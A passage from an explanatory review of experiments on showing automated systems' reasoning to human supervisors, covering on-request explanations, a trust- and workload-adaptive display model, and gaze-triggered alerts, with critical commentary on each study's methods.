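Having the choice did not make students better at telling right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of good advice when they could choose, about the same as with the permanent fuller display (92%) and more than with the simpler one (88%). Having the choice did not lead them to reject more bad advice in either experiment. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher after missions with a choice, perhaps because choosing takes effort. In the second, the differences in workload were not quite statistically significant.

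This was not an entirely fair test of letting people ask for information, because the fuller display did not significantly improve students' ability to judge the advice in either experiment. If the information doesn't help, people can't benefit much from choosing when to see it. The experiments also show that people leave information unopened, even when it is free.

Students also had a recommendation on every mission to prompt them, which the truck operator usually lacks. In *MRDrive* (Ebel, Miazga and colleagues, 2026), two people rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car with three assistants. One gave no explanations, one gave them unprompted and one gave them when a passenger touched the screen. The passengers requested explanations in the first three events but not during the last, an emergency stop. Two people can't establish a pattern, and Ebel and colleagues ran the trial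 only to demonstrate their simulator, but it's plausible that people don't ask for an explanation when something happens too fast.

For supervisors who watch a system rather than judge its proposals, the case for showing reasons on request therefore rests mostly on recommendations. Army researchers recommended it for aircraft, but they relied on a conclusion that their own reported results contradict.

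### A display that responds to trust and workload

If people can't tell when they need more information, software might be able to estimate when they do. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) developed and tested a complete method for doing this. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen, who were in half of them. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search in heavy armour took seven seconds and was always safe. A search in light armour took three seconds, but a participant who met gunmen was injured and lost another 20 seconds.

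The robot could report at three levels of transparency. At the low level, it reported whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had measured, and the high level added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could examine for themselves.

The method treats a person's trust and workload as hidden states, which software can't observe but can infer from her behaviour. Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process. It has four main parts:

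- States. Trust is either low or high, and so is workload, which gives four combinations.
- Observations. The software records whether the participant agrees with the recommendation and how long she takes to respond. Akash and colleagues assumed that trust affects only agreement and workload affects only response time.
- Actions. These are the things that can change her state: the current recommendation, whether the last one was right, and the level of transparency. The software can choose only the last of these.
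- Reward. The software tries to minimise the time lost through poor choices of armour and slow responses.

To fit the model, Akash and colleagues recruited 221 people online, each of whom completed one mission at each level of transparency. After excluding 25 people with unusually slow responses, they had 588 missions. They searched for the probabilities that made the recorded answers and response times most likely. Some of these probabilities describe how each action changes a person's state, and others link states to behaviour. For example, a person with high trust agrees with the robot about 98% of the time, while one with low trust almost never does.

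In the fitted model, more information did not always mean more work. The thermal images were the most likely to keep a person's workload high. But when workload was already high, the sensor bar was more likely than the simplest report to bring it down, perhaps because the simplest report left people unsure what to do.

### One decision, step by step

The model starts a mission with an 87% probability of high trust and a 69% probability of high workload. Suppose a participant agrees with the robot's first recommendation after two seconds. The full calculation first adjusts the starting probabilities for the effect of the robot's report. Without that adjustment, the software updates them as follows.

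For trust, it compares how likely agreement is in each state:

0.8714 × 0.9787 / (0.8714 × 0.9787 + 0.1286 × 0.0029) = 0.9996

It is now almost certain that she trusts the robot. The workload estimate uses the two distributions of response times. People with low workload take about 0.7 seconds on average, and people with high workload take about three. A two-second response is 4.7 times as likely with high workload as with low workload, so the probability of high workload rises from 69% to 91%.

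The robot now recommends light armour for the second building. For each level of transparency, the software estimates the time she will lose in this building and later ones, with later buildings counting for less. It weighs the two kinds of lost time with a number ζ between 0 and 1:

total reward = ζ × (decision reward) + (1 − ζ) × (response-time reward)

Both rewards are negative because they count lost seconds. With ζ = 0.50, a second lost through a poor choice of armour counts the same as a second spent responding, and the policy chooses the sensor bar when trust and workload are both probably high, as here. The bar gives her more information for judging the advice than the simplest report does, and is the most likely to reduce her workload. With ζ = 0.95, a second lost through a poor choice counts 19 times as much as a second spent responding, and the policy chooses the thermal images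 when trust is very probably high.

The decision reward has a weakness, because if she has only the recommendation to go on, she should ignore it and wear heavy armour in every building. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance that gunmen are present, so accepting the advice takes an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while wearing heavy armour takes seven.

The reward assumes the same 30% chance whether or not she has looked at the images and whether or not she agrees. After a recommendation of light armour, it therefore counts any fall in trust as a gain, even if she rejects good advice as often as bad. It counts the images as useful when they make her more sceptical, but not when they help her recognise which recommendations are wrong. For the truck operator, that help is the main reason to show an explanation.

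### How the adaptive policy compared with fixed displays

Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the policy, with ζ set to 0.50, 0.91 and 0.95, on 197 new participants in two studies. Each participant also completed at least one mission with a fixed display.

Among the fixed displays, the thermal images led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between the low and high levels on both measures. For example, the version with ζ = 0.91 led to better decisions but slower responses than a permanent sensor bar. A designer can therefore use ζ to trade accuracy against speed, but the adaptive display did not beat the best fixed display on either measure.

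It's also unclear whether estimating people's states contributed anything. A display that switched between levels at random would probably produce results between those of the fixed levels too. To show that the estimates help, researchers would have to compare the policy with a random one, or with a simple rule such as showing the images whenever the robot recommends light armour. If the simple rule did as well, there would be no need to model trust or workload.

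The observations are also ambiguous. A participant may respond slowly because she is examining seven images, which the model counts as high workload. She may agree because the images convinced her, which the model counts as trust. The method also needs regular answers. The truck operator gives none while she is only watching, so the software would have to infer her state from something else, most likely her eyes.

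### Cues for changes a supervisor has missed

Software can use gaze more simply, by checking whether a supervisor has looked at something important. *Eyes on the Mission* describes a test of this in a simulated command centre. Twenty-five military students each commanded a convoy crossing hostile territory, with three semi-autonomous drones scouting for missiles. The students had three large wall displays and a tabletop screen, and the researchers called them away twice in each trial for another task.

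An eye tracker recorded where the students looked on the main map display. If a student did not notice a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display highlighted it with a warning message, a change of colour or a blinking box. If she was already looking at the right place, no cue appeared. Each student completed one trial with the cues and one without.

The researchers scored performance on the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Overall, students scored significantly higher with the cues (p = .013), but only those who did the trial without cues first showed the improvement. Those who had the cues first did about equally well in both trials.

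The researchers suggest that students needed some experience before the cues could help them. But practice could produce the same pattern even if the cues helped everyone. Suppose the cues add five points and practice from the first trial adds another five. Students who get the cues second would improve by ten points, while those who get them first would score the same both times, because practice makes up for losing the cues. The order effect therefore doesn't rule out a real benefit. An experiment that gave the cues to only one of two groups would provide clearer evidence.

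In interviews, students were positive about the tool. One said the messages made them feel "a little more secure and aware". Others described using a message about a lost drone to decide whether to send another. Yet 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers suggest that information may influence decisions unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that students read the messages but did not realise they were a special feature of one trial.

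Cues that help without annoying anyone would suit the truck operator, who could search her map without them until she missed something. But the study did not include a workload questionnaire, and pupil size hardly differed between trials. The cues also did not significantly speed up students' first decision after an interruption. They showed events, such as a lost drone, rather than an automated system's reasons, so the experiment is better evidence for well-timed alerts than for well-timed explanations. The simulation also had data on every critical change, which a real truck's software would not have.

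### Reading a supervisor's state in real time

Eye trackers do not always work. In the command-centre study, the researchers discarded two students' trials with the cues because they could not calibrate the tracker. Even when the tracker is well calibrated, an operator may rest her eyes on a truck's video while thinking about a bridge. The software will then record that she has checked the truck and withhold the cue.

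*Smart Transparency* (2025) describes software for simulated air traffic control that used three seconds of eye movements to identify whether a person was monitoring aircraft, judging a recommendation or dealing with a fault. The display then changed to suit the task. The classifier scored 0.977 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications. If about 2% of its judgements were wrong, a display that updated every three seconds would show the wrong content about 24 times an hour.

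Twenty people then took part in a test of this display against a traditional one. Average workload was 57.3 with the adaptive display and 67.9 with the traditional one, and average performance was 86.4 compared with 78.3. These are the best results for an adaptive display among the experiments described here, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the printed averages and standard deviations imply differences of about 1.4 standard deviations for both measures, while the paper reports 0.90 and 0.85. Second, the researchers asked users which information they wanted before designing the adaptive display, so people may have preferred its content, whether or not it appeared at the right time.

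Workload is probably harder to detect than the type of task, especially when overload is rare. In the earlier example, the operator was overloaded for ten seconds six times an hour. Suppose software checks her workload every ten seconds, detects 90% of the overloaded periods and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In an hour, it will detect five or six overloads and raise about 18 false alarms. More than three quarters of the changes to her display will come when she doesn't need them.

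Even a correct reading of the operator's workload doesn't settle how the display should change. Hiding the panel when she is overloaded would give her less to read, but it might remove the explanation that would resolve her confusion. The armour experiment suggests this risk is real, since the simplest report was worse than the sensor bar at relieving high workload.

### When the display changes by itself

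A permanent panel lets the operator develop habits, such as checking each truck's route before its reason. If items come and go, she has to find out what is on the screen before she can use it.

Two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. In the first, when students could not choose their display, the simpler and fuller displays were mixed at random from mission to mission, and the fuller one did not speed up decisions. In the second, students used each display for 50 missions in a row and decided faster with the fuller one. The researchers think the mixing may have disrupted students' strategies for using the extra information. But they also changed other parts of the task, including a six-second preview of each mission, so the mixing may not have been the cause.

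Akash and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which leaves out any effect that changing the display itself has on trust and workload. They fitted the model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, then used it to control a display that sometimes changed rapidly from building to building.

The truck operator would also have to interpret an empty panel. It could mean that the trucks are driving normally, that the software has classified her as too busy to read, or that the eye tracker has stopped detecting her eyes. A status light could rule out the last possibility, but she would have to remember to check it.
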